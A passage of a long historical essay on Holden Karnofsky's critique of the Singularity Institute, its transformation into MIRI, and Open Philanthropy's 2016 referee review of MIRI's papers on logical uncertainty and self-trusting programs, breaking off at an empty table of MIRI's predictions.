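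None of the evidence Karnofsky asked for required a doctorate or a university post. Public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil endorsing SI's specific arguments would have shifted his views somewhat. He also repeated his 2011 suggestion that SI produce harmless innovations, preferably ones that would sell. These substitutes for academic credentials would have measured different things. An endorsement from Thiel, an investor, would have shown that SI could persuade a successful man, but not that specialists found its research sound.

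Karnofsky could not promise to read every comment on the post, but he offered to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words of reply if SI's executive director or a majority of its board endorsed them and cleared them for publication. A poor reply could lower his opinion, so SI had a reason to choose well. Muehlhauser designated his own July reply, an earlier comment on SI's reforms and Yudkowsky's post on tool AI, which together came to only 13,940 words.

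Karnofsky advised donors to withhold donations in the meantime. He believed that, given SI's finances, this would probably do more for its mission than donating, partly because it would give SI an incentive to improve. He did not want SI to lose all its funding, since he found the case for some funding stronger than the case for as much as it had. If new arguments changed his mind, he expected to try to raise money for SI himself.

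### SI's answer

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded that SI's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He thought that SI's people were more rational than most, but that they, like him, had often overestimated themselves. He also agreed that SI lacked impressive endorsements, and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that the leading AI textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work, which was more relevant evidence than Thiel's support because AI researchers had written the book. One of them, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, later helped to change Karnofsky's mind about AI risk.

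He resisted some of the proposed tests, saying that commercial products would distract SI from its main work and that nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next 30 years. He also argued that rationality predicts success only weakly, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable route to it. If he was right, SI's lack of achievements was only weak evidence against its rationality, but his argument gave Karnofsky no reason to believe that SI was rational.

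Muehlhauser said SI's activities were preparation for a serious Friendly AI team, which would need at least a few million dollars a year and brilliant mathematicians who cared about the problem. SI had to build a movement to find both, he said. Two former employees had committed the theft. SI had won judgments requiring them to repay all the money and had recovered several thousand dollars. It had also merged its bank accounts, which at least three staff members and the treasurer now checked regularly.

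Muehlhauser had already listed wider reforms in a comment under Karnofsky's post. Since September 2011, SI had built a proper donor database, adopted a strategic plan, and begun publishing monthly reports and tracking the cost of its projects. Its staff now kept work logs. SI expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and it had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up Yudkowsky's decision theory for a leading journal. Muehlhauser claimed only that SI was improving fast and finally reaching a basic level of competence.

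His list led to a public disagreement with Yudkowsky that bears on Karnofsky's advice to donors. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without more money than SI had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser replied that many of them cost very little and came straight out of a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he became director and telephoned SI's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant only that donations had kept SI going long enough to find Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. Both accounts are plausible. More money alone would not have fixed SI's management, but if donors had withdrawn a few years earlier, SI might have closed before Muehlhauser could reform it.

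Muehlhauser asked donors to compare SI with other groups working on AI risk. The main alternative was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford University. FHI had more prestige and published far more. He argued that SI was freer to hire people with unusual backgrounds and better at attracting new people. His examples were the Sequences, the Summit, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel by Yudkowsky that was surprisingly popular with mathematicians and computer scientists.

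Karnofsky thought SI's broad mission called for a more impressive organisation. He knew all three of Muehlhauser's examples and had enjoyed them, but he did not find them sufficient. A reader asked him what kind of organisation would be impressive enough, and how likely one was to appear within ten years if SI's donors put their money aside. This is a real difficulty for his position, because a donor who thinks a problem is urgent may do badly by waiting for a group that never forms.

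### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

SI soon gave up most of the activities that Karnofsky had thought irrelevant. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic and probability, which MIRI (2013) counted as the first in a series. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. In December SI sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, an unrelated organisation. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

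As part of the sale, SI agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. It had chosen a general name partly because researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which SI had been setting up, took over the training.

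In its April 2013 strategy, MIRI (2013) described itself as doing only research. After several months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, it had decided to do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It still helped to produce the Summit, but this took little work. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, outreach had outweighed research from 2006 to early 2013, which supports Karnofsky's complaint about its earlier activities. Under *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI left most of the remaining outreach to Russell and to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT.

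Mathematics also brought the academic attention that SI had lacked. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser wrote that Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of MIRI's first mathematical result within hours of its publication. Gowers had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. His interest meant more than an investor's because he could judge the argument himself, but it was not evidence that the result would make AI safer.

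### The conversations of 2013 and 2014

Karnofsky kept talking to MIRI, and on 27 October 2013 he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, also taking part. MIRI (2014) published a transcript. Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy, although he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. He wanted to know whether MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself or to publish results for others, whether its technical problems would be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people.

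Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making a careless project's AI safe by handing it results 30 years later. The builders would need to have cared about safety from the start. Muehlhauser agreed that safety had to shape the whole design, but he expected the quickest route to AGI to be a huge improvised mixture of machine learning and specialised programs. Given these two views, a donor could expect MIRI's theorems, even if correct, to help only if a cautious group built AI in a very different way and finished in time.

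Muehlhauser's reasons for the turn to technical work were that nobody else was likely to do it, that it attracted more capable people than strategy work did, and that universities took more notice of it. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. He also questioned the importance of reflection (a system's reasoning about itself) and thought researchers could add some safety measures later in development.

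Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years, whose workings nobody would fully understand. He did not see why an AI that contained one had to be dangerous. Yudkowsky was mostly content to include such a part, as long as it only described the world and had no control over how the AI rewrote itself, because a mistake in the rewriting could permanently change the AI's purpose. Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky underrated statistical testing, but Yudkowsky argued that 10,000 successes in a simulation are a poor guide to the first attempt in the real world, where conditions differ. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are mostly large neural networks, without the separate and carefully specified core that Yudkowsky had in mind. This makes his worry about testing more pressing, but also makes MIRI's approach harder to apply.

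On 16 January 2014, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed existential risk more generally. Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, which include disasters that most people would survive. He said that living standards and human control over nature had been flat for most of history and had risen steeply since the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody really knows what caused the rise, so a disaster that interrupted it might end it for good. He therefore saw little point in distinguishing sharply between these disasters and extinction. Yudkowsky replied that if permanent loss is what matters, an event with a 90% chance of causing it is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. He thought AI belonged near the top of that scale, because it could change the world in ways that existing trends would not predict.

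They did not settle the matter, but Karnofsky later cited the conversation as one that changed his view of MIRI's staff. He realised they expected to show that their main scenarios had a substantial chance of happening, at least 1% in some cases and at least 10% in others.

### Open Philanthropy takes up AI risk

Meanwhile, GiveWell Labs was becoming a much larger funder. In 2014 it took the name Open Philanthropy Project. It looked for causes that were important, neglected by other funders and possible to make progress on. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna, Amodei and Beckstead had all reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 post.

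Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky's 2016 personal account, gives the dates of the organisation's work on AI. Staff began a brief investigation in January 2014 and spoke to a few AI researchers. By June, Karnofsky guessed that people were neglecting the problem without a good reason, and he hoped to make it a priority if that proved true. Staff then paused this work until after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. By early 2015, Karnofsky believed the risk was real.

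Karnofsky still wondered whether the cause was neglected, because it had suddenly become popular and Elon Musk had made a large gift. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, and hired Daniel Dewey, a former FHI researcher, to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his mind that year about how soon AI might transform the world. In 2016 he publicly called the cause, by then one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist.

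Personal ties between the two organisations had also grown closer. On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving MIRI for a research position at GiveWell (Muehlhauser 2015, *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*). Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, succeeded him on 1 June with the board's unanimous support (Muehlhauser 2015, *June 2015 Newsletter*). Muehlhauser planned to go on supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor". Beckstead had left FHI for Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky believed that his changing social circle had influenced him, but only a little. These connections meant that Open Philanthropy was no longer a distant observer of MIRI, though they do not make Karnofsky's later judgments wrong.

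### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky had to revise his views on both AI risk and MIRI. In 2012 he had treated the silence of experts as evidence on both. He assumed that an important topic would have a community of qualified people, who had strong arguments against SI but could not be bothered to give them. Tool AI was his best guess at what those arguments were.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues took no interest in the subject or feared that it would make them look unserious, but he found no sign that they had concrete reasons for dismissing it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a better test. Karnofsky thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully stated, and would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of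 favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from Puerto Rico strengthened his impression that the hidden objections did not exist.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, concluded that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. This is a sensible inference from what he saw. If nobody has studied a question closely, a lack of endorsements is weak evidence against the people who have raised it. But his conclusion only removed an objection, and the claim that advanced AI is dangerous still needed direct arguments in its favour.

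His opinion of MIRI rose more modestly. He thought it had improved significantly since 2012, mainly because it had become more focused. He had once seen no sign that its staff suited the task, but now he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about AI risk than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. Still, he listed MIRI's improvement among the lesser reasons for his new opinion of AI risk, and he named no theorem or paper of MIRI's that had impressed him.

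He changed his mind partly because his standards had changed. In 2012 he had distrusted almost any project without quick feedback. After studying the history of philanthropy and science, he came to think that people had succeeded through careful reasoning alone more often than he had supposed. His examples were Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who had argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. He still considered feedback very valuable, but no longer necessary. This made it easier to fund MIRI even though it had not passed the tests he had set, such as making a product that people would buy.

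He also gave more weight to ideas that were popular among effective altruists, because effective altruists had noticed AI risk early. Their views were reasonable evidence about which problems deserved attention, but weaker evidence about MIRI itself, since many of MIRI's supporters belonged to the same community. Although no field specialised in AI risk, MIRI was now writing about logic, probability and decision theory, so there were plenty of experts to ask about its work.

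## What the 2016 referees said about MIRI's papers

By 2016 MIRI had been doing mathematical research full time for three years, and Open Philanthropy wanted specialists to judge the results before it decided on a grant. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy: four papers and one result it had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because a grant would help MIRI hire more people and it wanted to see what recent recruits could do. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who was by then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

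All five results belonged to the part of Agent Foundations that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". Agent Foundations was MIRI's theoretical research programme on what reliable reasoning and decision-making would be for a very capable AI. Four of the results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that are already settled by logic but would take too much computation to work out. The other dealt with programs that reason about programs like themselves.

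### How the review worked

Each of the four papers had two internal reviewers, drawn from four technical advisers: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah, a machine-learning researcher. Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and kept their names secret. Each paper had two external reviewers except the one on self-reasoning, which had one because so few people had the right background. These assignments add up to seven reports, although eight people were commissioned. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the unwritten result, which MIRI presented in person and later published as *Logical Induction* (2016).

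The external and internal reviewers answered different questions, which Nick Beckstead set out in an email that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, printed (Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*). Beckstead wanted the external reviewers to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they would be to get, and whether they improved understanding of "reasoning under deductive limitations", meaning reasoning by someone who cannot work out everything that follows from what they know. He did not want their opinion on AI risk, which he left to the internal reviewers. He wanted the internal reviewers to judge how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much it would help AI safety to do more work of this kind.

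This division was sensible, but it meant that no group judged everything. External reviewers who called a result insignificant were not judging its value for AI safety. The internal reviewers did judge that, but some of them said they were not well qualified to check the mathematics.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer, and talked with its staff many times. After the reports came in, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a day to discuss them.

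Open Philanthropy published nine of the reports in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They are all five external reviews of the three finished papers and four internal reviews of the same papers, written by the three advisers, out of four, who agreed to anonymous publication. The other two internal reviews of those papers remain private, as do all the reports on the unfinished draft and the unwritten result.

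### The reviewers' ties to MIRI and to the funder

Christiano had collaborated with MIRI and taken part in its November 2012 workshop. Dewey had been a MIRI research associate, as Open Philanthropy disclosed in May 2016. Amodei and Steinhardt had been complaining to Karnofsky about MIRI's strategy since at least 2013.

Some of the advisers were also close to Karnofsky personally. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to the AI company OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who by then both worked there, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The disclosure came some months after the reviews, so it does not show whether the three shared a house when the advisers wrote them.

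There may have been other ties. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and took most of the older ones off its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

These connections favoured different sides. Christiano's and Dewey's history with MIRI would, if anything, have made them kinder to it. Friendship with Karnofsky is more of a worry, because friends may share assumptions about how AI will develop, and the internal verdicts depended heavily on those assumptions. Karnofsky had written in May that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber", although his worry was that they would exaggerate the importance of AI risk, not that they would undervalue MIRI. The external reviewers were some protection against this, but they were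 anonymous, so readers cannot check whether they had ties of their own.

### A program that has to trust its successor

Benya Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, an expert on computer-checked proofs, wrote the paper on self-reasoning, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL". It had already appeared in the proceedings of a 2015 conference on theorem proving. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

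The problem concerns a program that may replace itself with a new version only after proving the new version safe. If the new version will also act on proofs, the old one must prove that any action the new one proves safe really is safe. If both versions use the same logic, the old version has to prove that its own logic proves only true statements. That would also prove the logic consistent, since a logic that proves only true statements never proves 0 = 1. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So a program of this kind can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

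It can approve a successor that uses a slightly weaker logic. Fallenstein and Kumar made logics of different strengths by assuming different numbers of "inaccessible cardinals". An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that mathematicians cannot reach it from smaller sets with their usual ways of building bigger ones. The sets below that size form a miniature mathematical universe in which all the usual axioms hold. Someone who assumes one more inaccessible cardinal can prove that the weaker logic's theorems are true in this universe.

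According to the external reviewer's summary, the main theorem is that any formula provable inside the miniature universe using n nested inaccessible cardinals is true in the full universe, as long as n + 1 of them exist. A program that assumes three such cardinals can therefore approve a successor that assumes two, which can approve a successor that assumes one, and so on until none are left. The programmer can make this chain of trust as long as they like, but has to choose a finite length at the start.

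This paper got the best report of the nine. The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such a tower to any depth in a general-purpose logic on a computer, and found the paper exceptionally well written. The reviewer estimated that roughly 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like this immediately, because it needs both advanced logic and advanced programming.

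The figure of 20 reflects how rare the training is, rather than how long the work takes. The same reviewer thought that universities could produce a few such people a year if they did not prefer more fashionable subjects, and that Fallenstein and Kumar had probably needed less than a year of combined full-time work. Specialists already knew that trust of this kind has to come in layers, and one of them had used inaccessible cardinals to build the layers. The connection with self-updating software and the working implementation were new. Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried it on a self-updating program, nor built the proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need. Soares agreed with all this, and wrote that Kumar was leading a follow-up project, which was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

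Both internal reviewers said they were not really qualified to judge the paper's technical merit, though one thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI paper they knew. They were less sure it would matter, and both doubted that advanced AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems.

One reviewer rated the paper "fairly typical" of AI safety research in its promise. The reviewer guessed that an AI could judge its own reliability much as people do, from evidence such as its past performance, and so might never face Gödel's obstacle. But the reviewer also thought that anyone who considered the question easily settled had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument. The reviewer expected this kind of work would probably be very relevant if people managed to prove strong guarantees about an AI while leaving it a rich and flexible choice of actions.

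The other rated it "less promising than usual". This reviewer expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it was useful. Theorem-proving agents, if they came at all, would come much later, so the problem was less urgent. The reviewer also thought there might be easier ways to avoid the problem. A programmer could add enough axioms to cover any finite number of generations, or let the program improve only certain parts of itself.

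Soares replied that nobody at MIRI meant to build AI out of theorem provers. He hoped to push developers of verification software towards tools that could handle self-modifying systems. MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. MIRI had tried letting programs improve in parts and found that it didn't help. A finite tower did help in a sense, and MIRI had no objection to picking a large number, but it was studying the obstacle for what it might reveal about good reasoning in general.

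That explains why MIRI found the problem interesting, but it also concedes much of the reviewer's practical point, since the tower Fallenstein and Kumar built was finite. The rest of the reply depends on a hunch that people can learn something from a puzzle about proofs that applies to machines that do not work by proof. Soares admitted that such "inchoate mathematical intuitions" were very hard to pass on. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. So far the reviewers' forecast has been more accurate, since the leading systems of 2026 can write formal proofs but do not decide everything by proving theorems.

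### Probabilities for the digits of pi

Nobody can compute the decimal digit of pi at position 10^100, but a sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about 1 in 10. Standard ways of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements do not allow this answer. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a reasoner who is certain of everything that follows from its assumptions must give the statement a probability of 0 or 1.

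In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) tried to say how a reasoner should estimate an answer it has not yet worked out. They started from the older idea of a "coherent" assignment of probabilities, in which every theorem has probability 1 and, for any two statements that cannot both be true, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. No program can compute a coherent assignment exactly, because it describes what someone would believe after thinking forever. A program can get closer and closer to one by producing new estimates at each stage n, but until it has computed a given digit of pi, it may give any estimate for that digit, however silly.

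Inductive coherence therefore restricts the estimates along the way. It applies to lists of statements that a computer can write out quickly, meaning that the time it needs to reach the nth statement grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It has three conditions:

1. The estimate for a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each statement in a list provably implies the next, then the estimate that the program gives the nth statement at stage n settles down to some limit.
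3. If there are three lists, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, then the program's estimates for those three at stage n approach a total of 1.

For pi, there are ten statements about the digit at position 10^n, that it is 0, that it is 1, and so on up to 9, and exactly one of them is true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the estimates for these statements must approach a total of 1, even while the digit itself would take far too long to compute. This is a real improvement on estimates that become coherent only in the end. But the conditions do not seem to require the ten estimates to be equal. A program might meet them while putting 0.91 on 7 and 0.01 on each of the other digits. The authors acknowledged this and wrote that they had no reason to expect their method to arrive at 1 in 10.

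They also gave an algorithm that meets the conditions. It draws programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and reads the output of each as a list of claims. It accepts the claims if they are consistent with everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards the program. The probability of a statement is the chance that this process accepts it. At stage n the algorithm draws about 2^n programs, runs each for 2^n steps, and searches proofs of length up to 2^n for contradictions.

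One external reviewer, who also researched how to make decisions with limited computing power, accepted that the theorems seemed correct but could not see why they mattered. The reviewer questioned why anyone should care about lists in which each statement implies the next, and saw no reason for real decision makers to meet that condition and no way for them to bring in what they already believed. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, the estimates still settle on a number, but it is unclear whether that number means anything useful.

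Another problem was the running time, which the reviewer calculated to grow double-exponentially, or roughly as 2^(2^n). That is about 4 billion steps at n = 5 and about 18 billion billion at n = 6, so in practice anyone using the method would have to stop at a very small n. But the guarantees only describe what happens as n grows without limit, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no general procedure could determine how far an early estimate was from its final value.

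The other external reviewer explained the paper using the example of pi, and described it as an attempt to get both the total of 1 and the 1 in 10. This describes MIRI's ultimate goal well, but the paper's result achieved less than that. Even so, the reviewer was "not extremely impressed", objecting that searching through every possible proof would become hopeless long before it produced reasonable probabilities. The reviewer also wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible answers and older methods did not.

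In the published internal review, the reviewer objected that a system could meet all three conditions and still be dangerous, because they allow it to be certain of something it has not proved, provided that it would correct itself with more time. The reviewer also thought that a system may be perfectly safe despite missing some patterns, if it knows how uncertain it is. They preferred work on actual learning systems, and gave the example of Q-learning, a popular method for training AI by trial and error. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how well things will turn out, and then devised a variant, double Q-learning, that corrects the error. The reviewer rated the paper somewhere between having "no special claim to relevance" and being "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result.

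Soares agreed that the paper lacked natural examples, and supplied one. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so the chance that all of them are true is zero, and a reasoner using such a method cannot assume ordinary arithmetic, but one using the new algorithm can. On speed, he replied that MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. He said the best existing definitions of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so he saw a doubly exponential algorithm as progress, mainly because it was computable.

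This is a good answer to someone who thought that MIRI was trying to write useful software. It does not address the lack of any guarantee at a finite stage, because a computable method can still be uninformative for as long as anyone can run it. Soares did not answer that reviewer's list of objections, only a closing remark that MIRI's authors were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", which the reviewer had based on a careless look at two or three other papers. Soares wrote that MIRI chose strange problems deliberately, because some deep problems might be easy but badly suited to the standard methods. He thought double Q-learning was good research that other people were already well placed to do.

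### Predictions whose answers arrive late

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor took a different approach to logical uncertainty. They wanted a program to learn patterns such as "about one digit in ten is a 7" from the results of small computations, and use them to predict the results of computations too large to run.

They treated this as online learning, in which a program makes one prediction after another and learns from the outcomes. The program can usually consult several forecasters and aims to do nearly as well as the best of them. The standard measure is regret, the program's total error minus that of the forecaster who turned out best. A good program's average regret per prediction should shrink towards zero. But larger computations take longer to finish, so here the outcomes arrive later and later, with no limit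 on the delay.

Garrabrant and colleagues used coin tosses to show what goes wrong. Forecasters predict the first toss of a fair coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and so on, always before seeing the result. The error on each prediction is the square of its distance from the outcome. The right forecast is always a 50% chance of heads, which gives an error of 0.25 each time. A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has an error of 0 on heads and 1 on tails.

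After four coins there have been 1,111 predictions, and the sensible forecaster's total error is about 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler's total is at most 111, even if all the earlier coins landed tails and although he knows nothing. If the next coin lands tails, his total will be much higher than the forecaster's, but the total of another gambler who always says tails will be much lower. Each new coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all the predictions so far, so the latest result outweighs all the earlier ones combined. No program can keep its regret low against both gamblers.

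They solved this by counting only some of the predictions. The algorithm, called EvOp for "eventually optimal", compares two forecasters on a sequence of predictions, each made after the outcome of the previous one is known. In the coin example this allows roughly one comparison per coin, so the gamblers can't get credit for the same lucky guess a thousand times. EvOp then follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best.

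For this to work, the panel has to include a "Bayes-optimal" forecaster for the kind of computation in question, one who always gives the best prediction the available evidence allows and predicts only things that people will eventually find out. EvOp's predictions then get closer and closer to that forecaster's. If the panel contains only fairly good forecasters, the theorem gives no guarantee. Learning can also be extremely slow, because EvOp throws away nearly all the evidence. The paper says that calling its bounds on the speed of learning "weak" is an understatement.

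#### The disputed proof

One external reviewer checked the proof and concluded that it did not establish the result, though it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The main complaints were about Lemma 7, on which the main result, Theorem 5, depended. According to the lemma, a Bayes-optimal forecaster's score against rivals can never get very bad. The proof followed the score from one comparison to the next and relied on the claim that, given what was known at the time, a rival's lucky gains should average out to zero.

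The reviewer objected that the quantities representing "what was known at the time" depended on the eventual number of comparisons, and so seemed to contain information about the future. With that information, the gains might no longer average out. The reviewer also objected that the paper applied a bound for a fixed number to a number that was itself random, and that it assumed without proof that its quantities form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends on the past only through the previous step.

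Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His co-author Jessica Taylor published a note confirming that the disputed quantities depend only on observations already made, and that they do form a Markov chain. MIRI added these clarifications to the paper. In the revised version, Garrabrant and colleagues bound the risk separately for each fixed number of comparisons and add up the bounds, which is close to the fix the reviewer had suggested. The reviewer had found real gaps in the written argument, but the theorem still seems to hold.

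The reviewer also pointed out that the paper was wrong to say Joulani, György and Szepesvári had assumed bounded delays, and that it had missed a paper by Quanrud and Khashabi. The revised version cites Quanrud and Khashabi but still describes Joulani and colleagues as assuming bounded delays.

#### Whether a simpler method would do

The same reviewer asked why the authors had not tried the simplest standard method, the exponentially weighted average. This averages all the forecasts, giving each forecaster a weight that falls exponentially as their errors add up. Soares answered that the coin example was designed to defeat it. In the case above, the gambler who says heads leads the sensible forecaster by at least 166 points after the fourth coin, which gives him practically all the weight. The program then forecasts heads with near certainty for the next 10,000 predictions, and half the time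 it is completely wrong. The paper shows that the natural remedy, giving later predictions less weight, also fails if the runs of predictions grow fast enough.

This was Soares's most successful reply to the referees, because it answers the question with an example anyone can check. The other external reviewer doubted that the example justified abandoning regret. The reviewer argued that regret is usually defined in terms of expected error, and that the sensible forecaster's expected error is lower than either gambler's. They disagree about whether the rival is chosen before the coins land, in which case the sensible forecaster has nothing to regret, or afterward, when there is always a lucky gambler to compare him with. But even if the reviewer was right about the definition, the exponentially weighted average has an expected error of about 0.5 on the next coin, twice the sensible forecaster's,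 so a program would still need some other way to find out which forecaster to trust.

#### How hard the result was

The external reviewers gave very different estimates of how hard the results were to derive. The reviewer who had found the gaps thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor who knew the field could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, and would need a month or two to write up a correct argument. The other wrote that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results "in a day or two".

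The shorter estimate is less convincing. That reviewer justified it by saying the authors had shown only that their algorithm finishes in a finite time, which is easy to prove. But the main theorem is that the algorithm's predictions approach the best possible ones, which is harder to prove. The reviewer also believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays, but the other reviewer listed people who had.

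Both external reviewers doubted the value of the result. One thought the setting too general and the algorithm completely impractical. The other found it almost self-defeating to study a problem that comes from a shortage of computing power by assuming unlimited computing power. That reviewer also questioned whether a program could tell different kinds of computation apart from only the order in which results arrived. Soares explained that MIRI imagined running every possible program and announcing each result as it came in, along with the program's number and running time. The learner would try to predict the predictable ones. He agreed that this was very difficult and said the difficulty was why the paper made such strong assumptions.

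The published internal review was more sympathetic to the subject. The reviewer thought that AI systems with a better theory behind them would probably be safer, and that this was already a relatively good reason to study logical uncertainty. But the reviewer thought the paper made little progress on it, because assuming a Bayes-optimal forecaster meant assuming that whoever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well, which was most of the problem to be solved. The paper's rating was similar to the one *Inductive Coherence* received from its internal reviewer. The reviewer also thought that MIRI tried very hard to make sure an AI starts with the right set of possible models of the world, whereas the reviewer would rather assume that people will get this wrong and build systems that can cope.

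Soares made little effort to defend the paper on its own. He called the review with the estimate of a day or two "quite good" and agreed with nearly everything in it. He thought neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was very compelling alone, and said MIRI was interested in how they fitted together. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, such as the ten chances adding up to 1, and the other gave a way to learn from observed patterns, such as each digit turning up a tenth of the time. The simple methods for these two tasks turned out to conflict, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The external reviewers could not easily see this, because each wrote about a single paper and MIRI was still keeping the combined result confidential.

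### The unfinished draft and the overall estimate

The remaining paper was an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy, "Optimal Predictors: A Bayesian Notion of Approximation Algorithms", also on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy described the paper's reviews as "very mixed". None of them is public, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed about the mathematics, the writing or the point of the work.

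Open Philanthropy concluded that both groups had found the work overall technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda was crucial to reducing the risks of AI. Some thought it could help but that progress would be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method of training large neural networks, produced an AI that transformed the world within 20 years.

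Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much work the results represented in total. It summarized their discussion by comparing the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the word "unsupervised" was important, because a supervised student would get substantially more done.

This was an impression from a conversation, and it covered only the results that MIRI had submitted. It fits the external reviews reasonably well on the amount of time involved, since even the admired paper on self-reasoning had probably taken less than a year of combined work. It fits them less well on the kind of person required, since few graduate students, supervised or not, would have been among the 20 or so people who could have started that project. The comparison was still unflattering, because seven people had written the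 four papers, which MIRI had picked as some of its best work from a year and a half.

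## MIRI's predictions and the dispute over whether the reviews were a fair test

Before sending the papers out, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict what the referees would say. Beckstead thought the predictions might help him interpret the results. He asked how likely the external reviewers were to find each paper "good", "bad" or "meh", or not to know what it was, and wanted similar forecasts for the internal reviewers. He also asked which verdicts a funder in his position should take seriously. He invited MIRI to propose something better if it thought the exercise was a waste of time.

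Soares replied with percentages that he said he had not thought about very hard. He dropped the "don't know" option and gave these figures for the external reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | Published external reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
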